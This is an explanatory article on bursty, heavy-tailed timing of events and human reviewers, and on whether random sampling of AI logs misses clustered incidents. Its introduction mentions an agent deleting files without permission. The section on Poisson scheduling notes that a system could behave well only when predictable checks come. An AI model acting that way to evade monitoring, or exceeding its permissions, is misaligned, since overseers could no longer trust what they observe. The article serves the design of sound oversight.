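# Bursty human reviewers and clustered events: does random sampling of AI logs miss them?

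## What are bursts, heavy tails and Poisson schedules?

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of conversations with users, commands that AI agents send to other software, and warnings from automatic filters. The logs are usually far too long to read in full, so human reviewers read a sample. Whether they find problems depends partly on when the problems happen and when the reviewers look.

Suppose a month of logs (30 days, or 720 hours) contains 100 serious events, such as an agent deleting files it had no permission to touch, and a reviewer can read 5% of the material. The events might be spread over the whole month, about one every seven hours. Or they might all fall within a single hour, perhaps because one user found a trick that worked and kept using it. A cluster is a group of related serious events that are close together in time or occur in the same session, account or model version.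 The miss probability is the chance that the reviewer sees none of the events in the cluster. Both months have the same number of events, and the reviewer reads the same share of each. Their miss probabilities may still differ, depending on what the 5% is a share of.

### Gaps between events

The inter-event time, or gap, is the time between consecutive events in a stream, such as the serious events in a log or one person's reviews. Bursts are short periods crowded with events, separated by long quiet periods.

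The usual baseline for judging burstiness is the Poisson process, which *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) describes as events occurring at random, at a constant rate and independently of each other. If a stream averages λ events per hour, the chance of exactly k events in a given hour is λ^k e^(−λ)/k!. The gaps between events follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a gap longer than t is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean gap.

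Mathematicians call this distribution memoryless because the time since the last event doesn't make the next one any more or less likely to come soon. If events come once an hour on average and nothing has happened for five hours, the expected further wait is still one hour.

A heavy tail means that large values are far more common than under an exponential distribution with the same mean. The standard example is the power law, in which the density of gaps of length t is proportional to t^(−α) above some shortest gap. If α = 2.5, the mean gap is three times the shortest one, and the chance of a gap more than ten times the mean is (1/30)^1.5, about 1 in 164. Under the exponential it is e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. For a stream that averages one event an hour, a silence of more than ten hours would occur about once a week under the power law and about once in two and a half years under the exponential.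 Under this power law, unlike the exponential, a pause that has already lasted long will probably last a good deal longer. After five hours of silence, the expected further wait is ten hours.

The comparison needs α above 2, because a power law with α at 2 or below has no finite mean. Some human records have exponents that low. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants built on logs of people's real computer use, fits an α of 1.50 to the gaps between people's interactions with AI. A finite record like that still has a mean, but it tends to climb as the record gets longer.

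Heavy-tailed gaps can arise without one event setting off the next. A Poisson process with a constant rate doesn't fit human activity, which stops when people sleep. Malmgren and Stouffer (2009), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, attribute the near-power-law gaps in email to daily and weekly cycles of activity.

### Putting a number on burstiness

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of the gaps between events divided by their mean. The gaps in a Poisson process follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the CV is 1. A perfectly regular stream has a CV of 0, and a bursty one has a CV above 1. Because CV has no upper limit, researchers often convert it into the burstiness coefficient, B = (CV − 1)/(CV + 1). *Burstiness and Memory in Complex Systems* (Goh and Barabási, 2008) introduced this measure.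 B is −1 for a perfectly regular stream, 0 for a Poisson process and close to 1 for an extremely bursty stream.

Suppose a reviewer opens transcripts at 9:00, 9:01, 9:03, 9:04, 9:06, 11:06, 11:08, 11:09, 11:11, 11:12 and 13:00. The ten gaps, in minutes, are 1, 2, 1, 2, 120, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 108. Their mean is 24 and their standard deviation is about 45.1, so the coefficient of variation (CV) is 1.88. The burstiness parameter B, which is (CV − 1)/(CV + 1), is 0.88/2.88, or 0.31.

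That looks low for someone who did ten of eleven reviews in two six-minute spells. Having so few reviews keeps B down. Kim and Jo (2016) showed in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* that the number of events limits how high B can go. With ten gaps, CV cannot exceed 3 and B cannot exceed 0.5. Their corrected measure, which rescales B so that its maximum is 1 again, gives 0.59 for the same morning.

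B can mislead even with long records. Stadlan, Birkett and Rife (2026) point out in *Ratio of Quantiles Indicates Burstiness with Fewer False Negatives* that B equals 1 for power laws with α above 2 and up to 3, falls to 0 at about 3.41 and is negative beyond that, so a stream with a heavy tail can score as more regular than chance. In their simulations, B was also too low on average, even with more than a thousand observations. They propose a measure that compares the distance between the median and the 99th percentile of the gaps with the distance between the median and the 75th, and they say that the field has no universally accepted metric. B seems good enough to tell a strongly bursty reviewer from a steady one, but it is a poor basis for ranking two reviewers with 50 reviews each.

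CV and B also don't depend on the order of the gaps, so shuffling the ten gaps above changes neither number. Yet order alone can create bursts. Goh and Barabási rearranged the gaps of a Poisson process so that short ones tended to follow short ones, and the stream looked bursty even though the gap lengths were the same. Their memory coefficient, M, is the correlation between each gap and the next. It is positive when short gaps tend to follow short ones and long gaps tend to follow long ones. For the invented morning, M is about −0.19 because each long pause has short gaps next to it, but nine pairs are too few to conclude much.

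In human records M is often close to zero. Karsai and Jo report a B of 0.914 and an M of 0.017 for one Wikipedia editor with about 1.1 million edits. M compares only neighbouring gaps, so it can be near zero while longer runs of gaps are strongly correlated (Jo and Hiraoka, 2019, *Bursty time series analysis for temporal networks*). The number of edits in each of the editor's bursts shows that the gaps don't come in random order. A burst here is a run of edits with no pause longer than some chosen limit. If the gaps were independent, the burst sizes would follow an exponential distribution, but they follow a power law.

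The Fano factor is calculated from counts instead of gaps. It is the variance of the number of events in equal periods, divided by the mean. A Poisson process has a Fano factor of 1 for any length of period. The month with all 100 events inside one clock hour has an hourly Fano factor of almost 100.

For other streams, the Fano factor depends heavily on the length of the period, so it means very little unless that length is stated. For the invented morning, from 9:00 up to but not including 13:00, it is 0.96 with one-minute periods, 3.75 with half-hours and 2.5 with hours. Rajdl, Lansky and Kostal (2020), in *Fano Factor*, a paper about the firing of nerve cells, give the general rule that when gaps are independent, the factor approaches 1 as periods get very short and the square of CV as they get very long.

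### Clumps that come from chance

Independent events still bunch up sometimes. If 100 events fall at random over 720 hours, about six of those hours will contain two or more events, and about one of the 30 calendar days will contain none. Two incidents within an hour are therefore not enough to show that events are clustered.

The best-known example comes from the flying-bomb attack on London in the Second World War, when people often claimed that the bombs fell in clusters. Clarke (1946), in *An Application of the Poisson Distribution*, divided 144 square kilometres of south London into 576 equal squares and counted the hits in each, 537 in all. Clustering would have produced more empty squares, and more squares with many hits, than the Poisson formula predicts. The formula predicted about 227 empty squares and about 7 squares with four bombs, and Clarke found 229 and 7. Only one square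 had five or more.

Shaw and Shaw (2019), in *The flying bomb and the actuary*, repeated the test with data from the original bomb-damage maps and got the same result for a similar area. But Clarke had deliberately chosen an area where the average density hardly varied, and north London was safer. Average rates can vary in logs too. A team that pools busy afternoons with quiet nights, or model versions with different event rates, can get a Fano factor well above 1 even if the events within each part are independent. A test for clusters needs to compare the observed rate with the rate expected at that hour and from that model.

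### Events, schedule and reviewer

Reviewing involves three sets of times: when serious events happen, when a reviewer is scheduled to look, and when the reviewer actually looks. The time between two successive looks is the review gap. Any one of the three sets can be bursty while the other two are not.

Suppose a computer randomly schedules Tuesday's checks for 10:12, 11:40, 14:05 and 14:50, but the reviewer has meetings until late afternoon and does all four at 16:30. The schedule followed a Poisson process, but the reviewer worked in a burst. The checks still cover what they were meant to cover, though late, if the reviewer opens the stored logs for the four scheduled times. If the reviewer instead looks at what the system is doing at 16:30, they have checked only one moment instead of four.

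Software that measures the internet can have a mild form of this problem. *Framework for IP Performance Metrics* (Paxson, 1998) describes a program that waits for a random interval, takes a measurement, and repeats. Each measurement takes time, which delays all the later ones. The most exact remedy is to generate all the measurement times in advance and keep to them. Paxson also advises testing the actual times as well as the planned ones.

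"Poisson" can refer to two very different statements. The first, "serious events follow a Poisson process", is an assumption about the world, and it can be false. Such assumptions are common, and Barabási, in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, mentions their use in accident statistics, inventory control and call-centre staffing. Stadlan and colleagues give the example of an emergency call centre, where the assumption may be adequate for a typical hour of a typical day but fails over longer periods, when storms, holidays and major accidents bring flurries of calls.

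Software can depart from a constant rate even more sharply. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 days of activity on Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in a single day, about 13 times the daily average, and fell below 10,000 a day a week or so later. The paper traces both shifts to changes in the instruction files that the agents follow. One edited file can therefore change the rate for thousands of agents at once, though these were ordinary comments and give little evidence about how serious incidents are spaced.

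A team can choose to check at Poisson times by using a random number generator, whatever the timing of the events. Paxson gives two reasons to prefer this to checking at fixed intervals. Fixed checks may keep hitting the same phase of something that repeats, such as an hourly job. They are also easy to anticipate, so anything able to change its behaviour briefly can look good when checked. With exponential gaps, nobody can predict the next check from the earlier ones. The drawback is an occasional long wait. At an average of one check a day, about 5% of the gaps will exceed three days. A team can cap the gaps, but then a check becomes predictable as the cap approaches.

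### Two meanings of "Poisson sampling", and three ways to read 5%

Paxson uses "Poisson sampling" to mean observing at random moments separated by exponentially distributed gaps. In survey statistics, the same term means including each item in a population independently, with its own probability, which need not involve time. When that probability is the same for every item, statisticians call the method Bernoulli sampling, and Paxson calls it geometric sampling. A company that reports "Poisson sampling" of its logs could be using the term in either sense, and a reader who cares about clusters has to find out which.

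Per-item sampling is a form of survey sampling in which the team chooses each log entry for review independently, with the same probability. If a month has 200,000 entries and the probability is 5%, the reviewer gets about 10,000 entries, give or take a hundred or so. They come from all over the month, with more from busy hours than from quiet ones.

In time-window sampling, the team picks stretches of time at random, and the reviewer reads everything logged in them. With a 5% sample of a 720-hour month, the reviewer reads every entry from 36 hours, in context, and none from the other 684. If some hours are much busier than others, those 36 hours may contain well over or under 5% of the entries.

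A spot check is a look at what a system is doing at a chosen moment. Because a moment has no length, the number of spot checks describes them better than the percentage of time they cover. The chance of catching a serious event depends on that number and on how long the event stays visible. An agent that spends forty minutes copying data it shouldn't have is much easier to catch this way than one that sends a single bad command.

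## Do people act in bursts, and why?

Most evidence on the timing of human activity comes from records that organisations keep for other reasons, such as email server logs, phone bills and lists of library loans. In 2005 Barabási examined the log of a university email server. The gaps between one user's sent emails followed a power law with an exponent α of about 1. Barabási also pointed to similar patterns in instant messages, print jobs, currency trades and online games.

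An α of 1 means that every tenfold range of lengths holds the same share of the gaps, so this user would have about as many gaps between 10 and 100 minutes as between 1 and 10 minutes. The pattern can't continue forever, because the equal shares would add up to more than 100%. Researchers therefore cut the law off at some longest gap and call the result a truncated power law.

### Records of individual people

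Many of the early records pooled the actions of many people, and pooling alone can create a heavy tail. If some people send a hundred emails a day and others send one a week, the combined list of gaps between each person's emails will contain far more long gaps than an exponential distribution predicts, even if each person's emails follow a Poisson process. Vázquez, Oliveira and colleagues therefore analyzed each person separately in *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*.

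| Activity | Record | What they timed | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | About 250,000 visitors to a Hungarian news portal, one month | Gaps between page downloads | About 1 |
| Email | 3,188 university accounts, 129,135 messages | Gaps between sent emails, and delays before replies | About 1 for both |
| Library loans | 2,247 borrowers at a US university, 48,409 loans, three years | Gaps between loans | About 1 |
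| Stock trading | One broker, 54,374 trades, about four years | Gaps between trades, leaving out nights | 1.3, with a cutoff at about 76 minutes |
| Letters | Darwin (14,121 letters sent and received), Einstein (30,801) and Freud (5,858) | Delays before replies | About 3/2 |

The exponents for individual web users, emailers and borrowers scattered around 1. To test whether the scatter reflected real differences between people, the researchers simulated 10,000 people who all had an exponent of exactly 1, and the fitted exponents scattered in a similar way. So people may well share one exponent, but the evidence is weak because some of the fits used little more than 10 loans or 15 emails.

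For the letters, Vázquez and colleagues measured waiting times, which run from the arrival of a task to its completion. These can be very different from inter-event times. Someone who answers 40 emails between 16:00 and 16:30 has 39 short gaps between replies, even if some of those emails arrived that morning and one arrived months earlier. The archives give only the dates of Darwin's and Einstein's letters. Both men wrote on most days, so the gaps between their letters were rarely long, but their replies took anything from days to years.

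Reply delays are hard to measure in email too. The server log doesn't record which messages are replies, so the researchers counted person B's next email to person A as the reply to A's last one, whatever it was about.

### Why a to-do list produces long waits

Barabási argues that people act in bursts because they do the most important task first. In his model, a person has a list of L tasks, each with a priority that is a random number between 0 and 1. At each step the person does the highest-priority task with probability p, and otherwise does a task picked at random. A new task with its own random priority then replaces the finished one.

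Waiting times follow a power law with α = 1 when p is close to 1, and an exponential distribution when p is 0 and every choice is random. Doing tasks in the order they arrive also doesn't produce a power law, as long as the tasks don't vary too much in length. The number of tasks on the list hardly matters, and two are enough to produce the power law.

The case of two tasks shows where the long waits come from. After each step, one task is left over. Suppose its priority is 0.01. Someone who always does the more important task will get to it only when a new task arrives with an even lower priority, which happens about once in 100 steps. The new task then becomes the leftover. Its priority is on average half as high, so it will probably wait even longer. Almost every other task is more important than the leftover and gets done at once. Each change of leftover multiplies the priority by a random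 fraction, which spreads the waits roughly evenly over tenfold ranges, as α = 1 requires.

If p were exactly 1, the leftover task's priority would keep falling towards zero and the model would never reach a steady state. Occasionally choosing a task at random prevents this by clearing the old task.

Vázquez and colleagues give an exact solution for a list of two tasks. The share of tasks done at the first opportunity is 1 − [(1 − p²)/4p] × ln[(1 + p)/(1 − p)], which is 97.3% when p = 0.99. The average wait is two steps for any p below 1, because one of the two tasks leaves the list at every step. The other 2.7% of tasks therefore wait about 39 steps on average, and about 1 task in 350 waits more than 100 steps. If the person always chose at random, the average wait would still be two steps, but a wait of more than 100 would practically never happen.

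Barabási found no correlation between the size of an email and the time before the reply. He checked because long waits could also occur without people prioritizing some emails over others, if long emails took longer to answer.

However, the model explains waiting times, whereas most of the data are inter-event times. In the model, the person does one task per step, so the gaps between actions are all equal. Vázquez and colleagues suggest two ways to connect waiting times to inter-event times. People may keep "do email" on their list as a single item, which goes back on the list with a new priority after each session. The gap between sessions is then the time that the item waited. Or two people may take turns writing to each other, so that the gap between A's emails is B's wait plus A's wait. Both are plausible, but for web browsing, library loans and trading, nobody knows when a task joined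 the person's list, so these data can't be used to test either explanation.

### A list that can grow

Letters can pile up, so a task list of fixed length doesn't model them well. Vázquez and colleagues instead use an older model in which tasks arrive at random at an average rate λ and the person can complete them at an average rate μ, always taking the most important one first. The ratio λ/μ is the utilisation, the share of the person's capacity that arriving work takes up.

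In this model the density of waiting times is proportional to t^(−3/2) e^(−t/t₀). The second factor cuts off the power law at around t₀, which equals 1/[μ(1 − √(λ/μ))²]. At 50% utilisation, t₀ is about 12 times the average time a task takes, rising to about 380 times at 90% and about 40,000 times at 99%. The power law has no cutoff only when tasks arrive at exactly the rate they can be completed.

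The exponent 3/2 comes from how the length of the list changes. When arrivals match capacity, the list is as likely to grow by one task as to shrink by one, so its length follows a random walk. The least important task waits until everything else is done, which happens when the walk returns to zero. The density of that return time falls as t^(−3/2).

Barabási had pointed out that something would have to keep arrivals and capacity equal, and that for most of the email users they weren't. Vázquez and colleagues avoid this problem for letters by assuming that the writers were overloaded. The list of unanswered letters then grows forever and some never get a reply, but the waiting times for the answered letters still have an exponent of 3/2. Darwin, Einstein and Freud answered only 32%, 24% and 31% of their letters, which is consistent with overload. The assumption doesn't explain the email data,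 where the exponent is about 1.

### Is it really a power law?

Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral, at Northwestern University, reanalysed the email data and disagreed with almost everything in the original paper. They set out their objections in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* (2005), and more fully in *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*.

Of the 3,188 accounts, 759 sent no emails in the 83 days and 370 sent only one. One account sent 9,431 and received none, so it was probably a bulk mailer. The researchers kept 1,152 accounts that looked like they belonged to ordinary, reasonably active people. For Barabási's example user, 9% of the gaps between emails were three seconds or shorter. Two of the researchers tried sending about twenty emails as fast as possible, without writing anything, and couldn't get the gaps below three seconds.

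Then they compared the power law with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. Under a power law with α = 1, the logarithm would be equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. They could make the comparison for 1,016 users. They tested the power law only on gaps between 100 and 10,000 seconds, the range they say Barabási meant it for. Even when they started from a 95% probability that the power law was right, that probability fell to practically zero by the 932nd user. For the reply delays of 724 users, a mixture of two log-normals fit best, with one peak typically at about an hour and the other at about two days.

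The statistics are less decisive than they look, because Stouffer and colleagues used the p-value from a goodness-of-fit test where Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each model. They also fixed α at exactly 1. Still, a law with no typical waiting time does not easily explain the peaks at an hour and two days.

Their objections to the priority-list model seem stronger. Barabási ran one version with 100 tasks and p = 0.99999. That list takes about ten million tasks to settle down, or nearly 300 years at 100 emails a day. Once it has settled, it contains only tasks of extremely low priority, and the person does almost every new task (99.9%, according to the 2005 comment) the moment it arrives. People with thousands of emails in their inbox also can't keep track of the priority of each.

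All three referees at *Nature* rejected the comment, so its authors posted it online. Barabási, Goh and Vazquez also replied online, in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*. They say the very short gaps appear because the server splits long lists of recipients into batches, and that these gaps have no bearing on a claim about long ones. They accept that a log-normal may fit some users just as well, but think the record is too short to tell the two distributions apart. They also ask what would produce a log-normal, since their critics had offered no mechanism.

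Barabási and his co-authors also defend the model's prediction that a large share of replies are immediate. If an email arrives at 9:00 and the recipient first looks at 11:56 and answers at once, the log shows a wait of almost three hours, but the email spent hardly any time on the recipient's to-do list. They therefore measured the wait from the first email the recipient sent to anyone after the message arrived, and a large peak of immediate replies appeared.

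Stouffer and colleagues weren't persuaded. If that first email is the reply, the new waiting time is zero by definition, but the plot shows it as 1. None of the new waiting times fall between 1 and 60 seconds, where the model predicts a smooth decline. The redefinition rests on a fair point about what a log can measure, but it doesn't make the model fit the data.

The argument over whether the distribution is a power law or a log-normal is a narrow one, because a broad log-normal also has a heavy tail. Stadlan and colleagues note that some researchers avoid measuring burstiness and simply plot the distribution and point to the parts that resemble a power law. For someone who needs to know how often a pause will exceed a day, counting such pauses is more useful than deciding which distribution they follow.

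### The calendar and the session

A work schedule can make a steady person look bursty. Suppose someone sends emails independently, at an average rate of one an hour, but only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays. Within working hours this is a Poisson process, with a burstiness coefficient B of 0. Over the whole week, the four nights between workdays and the weekend add long gaps. The mean gap between emails is then 4.2 hours and the standard deviation is about 11.2 hours, so the CV is about 2.7 and B is about 0.45.

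Malmgren and Stouffer built a model on this idea but added a second element. They imagine a student called Katie, who sends three emails before a morning class, one after lunch and four more in the evening, and then has no access to email all weekend. In their model, the cascading Poisson process, email sessions start at a rate equal to the average number of sessions per week multiplied by one factor for the time of day and another for the day of the week. Within a session, emails follow a Poisson process with a constant, much higher rate. The session ends after a random number of emails, and the wait for the next one begins.

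They expected a truncated power law to predict too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours, because people who email at similar times each day often leave about 24 hours between sessions. The data confirmed this. They then tested both models on 394 accounts. For each user, they simulated records from the fitted model and checked whether the real record differed from the model's predictions by more than chance would explain. At the 5% level, the test rejected the cascading Poisson process for one user and the truncated power law for 344. They report similar results when they replace the truncated power law with a log-normal, the distribution that members of the same group had earlier favoured.

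The test rejected the model for only one of 394 users, which is suspiciously few, because a test at the 5% level should reject even a perfectly correct model for about 20. The log doesn't show where sessions begin and end, so the researchers had a computer search for the sessions that made the model's gaps match the real ones most closely. This search probably makes the model hard to reject. The result shows that cycles and sessions can reproduce the gaps in email, but not that they cause them.

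Malmgren and Stouffer describe the heavy tail as a consequence of daily and weekly cycles, which explain why Katie sends no emails overnight. But their model also needs sessions to explain why she sends four in a row in the evening. They attribute these runs to the ease of carrying on once she has started.

### Letters over a lifetime

*On Universality in Human Correspondence Activity* (Malmgren, Stouffer and Campanharo, 2009) extended the model to the letters of 16 writers, performers, politicians and scientists. The archives give only the date of each letter, so the model can't include the time of day, and the day of the week added nothing useful. Instead, the model lets a person's need to write change over time. The archived letters show Einstein sending letters about 50 times as often late in life as early on, partly because he became famous and partly because secretaries kept better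 copies.

The researchers divided each life into periods of at least 52 weeks. For each period, the model has a constant rate of starting to write and a probability of writing another letter after finishing one. Across Einstein's 54 periods, the test would reject a correct model about 2.7 times by chance, and it rejected this one twice. It didn't reject the model overall for any of the 16 people. Sessions mattered more for some people than for others, and at different ages. Einstein rarely wrote several letters in a row before 1910, but after 1933 he sent about 34% of his letters in such runs.

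Within a single period, the tail of the gaps was roughly exponential. The heavy tail appeared when the researchers combined periods with very different rates, much as it does when the records of different people are pooled. When they rescaled time so that each person's expected rate was constant, the gaps for the 16 letter writers and for 16 email users followed the same exponential curve. They concluded, contrary to Vázquez and colleagues, that letters and email don't belong to two separate classes of behaviour.

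That conclusion has a weakness, because Malmgren and colleagues studied the gaps between letters sent, while the exponent of 3/2 describes how long letters waited for a reply. Their model covers when Einstein wrote but not which letters he answered, so the reply delays could still come from priorities. It also uses two parameters for each period, or 108 for Einstein alone.

### Does the order of the gaps matter?

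If one email makes another more likely, short gaps should follow short gaps more often than they would by chance. Anteneodo, Malmgren and Chialvo (2009), in *Poissonian bursts in e-mail correspondence*, looked for this pattern in the same 394 accounts. They used the Fano factor and the Allan factor, which measures how much the count of events changes from one period to the next. Both factors are 1 for a Poisson process with a constant rate.

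Both factors stayed close to 1 for periods of up to a few minutes and rose for longer periods. The researchers then shuffled each user's gaps into a random order, and the Fano factor barely changed. So the rise comes from the lengths of the gaps and depends little on their order. Records simulated from the cascading Poisson process gave similar curves. When the researchers rescaled time to even out the changing rate, the Fano factor returned to about 1.

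They conclude that email is "no more bursty or correlated than a Poisson process", but the Poisson process they mean has a rate that rises and falls with the time of day, the day of the week and the start of each session. A person who follows it still has long silences and busy spells.

The shuffling test also can't settle the dispute with Barabási, because shuffling would change nothing either if a priority list produced independent gaps from a power law. The rescaling is partly circular, since it uses sessions that the computer had already fitted to the data.

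### Bursts that remain within the day

Jo, Karsai and colleagues (2011) tested the calendar explanation more directly in *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* by removing the calendar's effect from data on 322 million phone calls by 5.2 million people over 119 days. They stretched time during busy hours and compressed it during quiet ones until the average call rate was flat, then measured the gaps between calls again.

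Removing the weekly pattern reduced burstiness but didn't eliminate it. For one person with 200 calls, B fell from 0.202 to 0.174. For the most active person the researchers examined, with 3,197 calls, it fell from 0.469 to 0.254. The researchers conclude that the cycles don't have much effect on individuals' burstiness, which is true of the first caller but describes the second poorly, since that person's B fell by nearly half. *Universal features of correlated bursty behaviour* (2011) reports that long runs of calls in quick succession also remain after this adjustment, although daily cycles explain some of the correlation.

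Wikipedia gives much longer records. Gandica, Carvalho and colleagues (2016), in *On the origin of burstiness in human behavior*, studied ten years of edits to the English Wikipedia by people with at least 2,000 edits each. The average B was 0.77. The average memory coefficient M was 0.125, which is small but reliably above zero. The most active editors had a clear 24-hour rhythm.

The researchers sorted each editor's gaps by the hour of the day in which they began. If the daily rhythm caused the heavy tail, the distribution should change from hour to hour. It had much the same heavy tail in all 17 hours with enough data. Malmgren's account of letters relies on rates that change over the years, so the researchers also split the histories of four very active editors into ten equal periods. One editor's B was 0.617 overall and ranged from 0.549 to 0.738 across the periods. So the burstiness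 of these editors' records doesn't come from combining different stages of their lives.

*Stationarity of the inter-event power-law distributions* (Gandica, Carvalho and colleagues, 2016) repeated the test on 69 extremely active editors of the English, Spanish, French and Portuguese Wikipedias. The power-law exponent averaged 1.59, and for the English editors it varied by only about 5% from one hour of the day to another. The gaps between one Twitter user's 8,266 posts followed the same power law at every hour, with an exponent of about 1.

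However, the study left out gaps longer than seven hours. That excludes most nights and every weekend, so the results don't show how much of the longest pauses is due to daily and weekly schedules. People who edit Wikipedia this much also may not be typical of people in general.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Gandica and colleagues think that starting an activity takes an effort that depends on the time of day, and that continuing takes little, which is much like Katie's sessions. The cascading Poisson process also predicts that some burstiness will remain after daily and weekly cycles are removed, because the sessions remain. The phone and Wikipedia data therefore count against the claim that nights and weekends explain everything, but much less against the model itself. They do cast doubt on its assumption of a single constant rate within sessions, which would tend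 to produce a bend between short and long gaps where the Wikipedia data show something close to a straight power law.

### One action leading to another

In a self-exciting model, every action makes another more likely for a while. In the usual version, the Hawkes process, the rate of events starts at a base level ν, each event raises it by α, and the increase decays exponentially at a rate β. (This α is not a power-law exponent.) Each event triggers α/β further events on average, and those can trigger more, so one spontaneous event leads to a group of 1/(1 − α/β) events on average, including itself. If α/β is 0.8, the average group has five events.

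In *Self-exciting point process modeling of conversation event sequences* (2012), Masuda, Takaguchi and colleagues fitted this model to face-to-face conversations recorded by electronic devices that staff carried in Japanese company offices. They removed the nights and used only days on which a person had at least 40 conversations. Most of the 210 people with enough data still had a CV above 1, so office workers can be bursty within a working day.

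The model matched each person's average gap closely and their coefficient of variation fairly well, but it matched the order of the gaps badly. In a Hawkes process of this kind, strong self-excitation makes the gaps more variable and also makes short gaps follow short ones, so variability and clustering should rise together, but they didn't in the real conversations.

A Hawkes process and a changing rate can leave very similar records. *Maximum entropy temporal networks* (2025) points out that, for contacts between pairs of people, both give a B above 0, but earlier events affect later ones only in the Hawkes process. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to fit a Poisson process with a changing rate as well as one with a constant rate.

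The largest recent study, Zhang, Tan and colleagues' *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026), analysed 6.6 million records of volunteering in Shenzhen between February 2020 and September 2023. Of the 24,234 volunteers with at least 50 events, 66.8% were bursty, meaning that the burstiness parameter B was at least 0.3 and a power law fitted the gaps between their events better than an exponential. A Hawkes process fitted significantly better than a constant-rate Poisson process for 79.7% of the bursty volunteers, and the researchers conclude that self-excitation drives most of the bursts.

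But the period included a pandemic, lockdowns and their end, and a Poisson process with a changing rate would also fit better than one with a constant rate. Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge this. When they fitted the Hawkes process to the full period, each event appeared to trigger about 0.92 others for the median volunteer, which they attribute to changes in the underlying rate. They also treat an M close to zero in volunteer groups as a sign of self-excitation, which seems to conflict with Masuda's finding that strong self-excitation raises the correlation M measures.

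Their test of the daily cycle is weak too. Restricting the data to the hours between 7:00 and 23:00 hardly changed B, but 98% of the activity fell in those hours. The power law in their data starts at gaps of about a week, so nightly breaks could not explain it. Their evidence for an effect of the pandemic is more convincing. They compared each of 1,204 volunteers before and after China relaxed its restrictions in December 2022, and 86.5% were burstier before. Some of that difference may arise because the first period lasted about 33 months and the second about 10, and a longer record can contain longer pauses.

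The paper also simulated 50 volunteers by having a language model decide every hour whether to take part. Their median B was −0.14, slightly more regular than chance. When a Hawkes process fitted to the real volunteers set the times for asking the model, B rose to about 0.37. The timing in the simulation therefore depended largely on when the software asked the model.

Long pauses can also arise without a calendar or list of priorities. In a model Karsai and Jo describe, the longer a person has waited, the more likely they are to keep waiting. After t steps without an event, the chance of waiting one more step is [t/(t + 1)]^μ. Multiplying these chances gives a probability of n^(−μ) that a pause which has lasted one step will last at least n steps, which is a power law. In their review of the field, Karsai and Jo call bursty dynamics "extensively explored yet not fully understood", and the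 evidence supports that description.

### Which pauses can a schedule allow for?

Barabási and his critics agree that people don't act at a constant average rate, and the critics showed this for Einstein's letters even within a single year, 1931. Whichever explanation is right, a schedule based on one steady rate around the clock will therefore allow for too few long pauses.

The explanations differ in how predictable the pauses are. The office worker who emails once an hour is silent from 17:00 on Friday to 9:00 on Monday, and a manager can assign those 64 hours to someone else months in advance. A pause that comes from a priority list might begin on a Tuesday morning because something more urgent turned up, and it won't be on any calendar. Most people probably have both kinds, in different proportions. Planning around the week would have removed nearly half of B for the busiest caller in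 the phone data and about a seventh of it for the person who made 200 calls.

To shorten pauses of the second kind, people would have to change how they choose their work. In the two-task model, picking a random task one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred lowers the cutoff on waiting times from about 200 steps to about 20, while the average wait stays at two steps. If the main obstacle is getting started, as the Wikipedia studies suggest, a fixed time to begin might help more. None of these studies tested either remedy on real people.

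## Do human reviewers work in bursts?

Someone else often chooses a reviewer's items, deadlines and shifts, so reviewers may have fewer long pauses than people answering email.

Most records of reviewing show how long each item waited, not the gaps between one person's reviews, and the two can differ as much as they do for email. Suppose 20 transcripts reach a reviewer at random moments each week, and the reviewer reads them all on Friday afternoon, five minutes apart. The waits are spread evenly between zero and seven days, with a CV of about 0.58, so they vary less than exponential waits would. But of every 20 gaps between reviews, 19 last five minutes and one lasts almost a week, so their CV is about 4.3 and B is about 0.62.

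### Referees with a reminder

In *How important tasks are performed*, Hartonen and Alava (2013) studied how long scientists took to complete referee reports for two physics journals, the *Journal of High Energy Physics* (7,908 reports) and the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics* (2,558). The first journal sends referees an automatic reminder after 28 days, and the second after 21. The times didn't follow a power law, which the researchers attributed to a "deadline effect".

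In their model, the referee first puts the review off for a random time between zero and the reminder date. The referee then does a series of tasks, many unrelated to the review, that take about 15 minutes each on average. Every task has the same small chance of being the one that finishes the report. For papers rejected in the first round, the fitted chance is one in a thousand, so this second stage takes 10.4 days on average. Adding the average initial delay, which is half of the 21-day reminder period, gives 20.9 days for the *Journal of Statistical Mechanics*, close to the actual average of 20 days and 22 hours.

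The second stage alone has an exponential distribution. Adding the first stage lowers the CV to about 0.58, because it raises the average a lot and the spread only a little. So in this model the low CV comes from referees putting the work off for a few weeks at most. The journal with the later reminder got its first-round reports one to four and a half days later on average, depending on the verdict. But the two journals serve different fields, so the reminder may not be the reason.

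In *Review times in peer review*, Mrowinski, Fronczak and colleagues (2015) also measured time to complete a review. They followed 323 invitations to review 58 papers for a chemistry journal. Reviewers the editor didn't know personally took 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 11 days (a CV of 0.55). The editor sent an inquiry to anyone who hadn't answered the invitation after about a week, and another to anyone who hadn't delivered a report 25 days after agreeing to write one.

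The tail can therefore be thinner than an exponential's when reviewers have deadlines and reminders. But these figures cover only finished reviews, and only 43% of invitations led to one, or 31% when the editor didn't know the reviewer. A team that reviews AI logs would similarly underestimate its delays if it timed only the items that someone eventually read.

### Programmers' commits

Qarkaxhija, Capraro and colleagues (2025), in *Bursts and Triggers*, measured the gaps between commits (saved changes to the code), rather than between reviews, in 51 open-source software projects. B averaged 0.54 for projects as a whole (a CV of about 3.3) and 0.39 for individual developers in the most active fifth (a CV of about 2.3).

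The researchers then shuffled the commit times within each project, so that each developer kept the same number of commits but got random times from the project's history. The average B for individuals fell to 0.13. The difference shows that developers have bursts of their own, beyond the project's busy and quiet periods. It doesn't show why, because the shuffle also removes the effect of each person's working hours and holidays.

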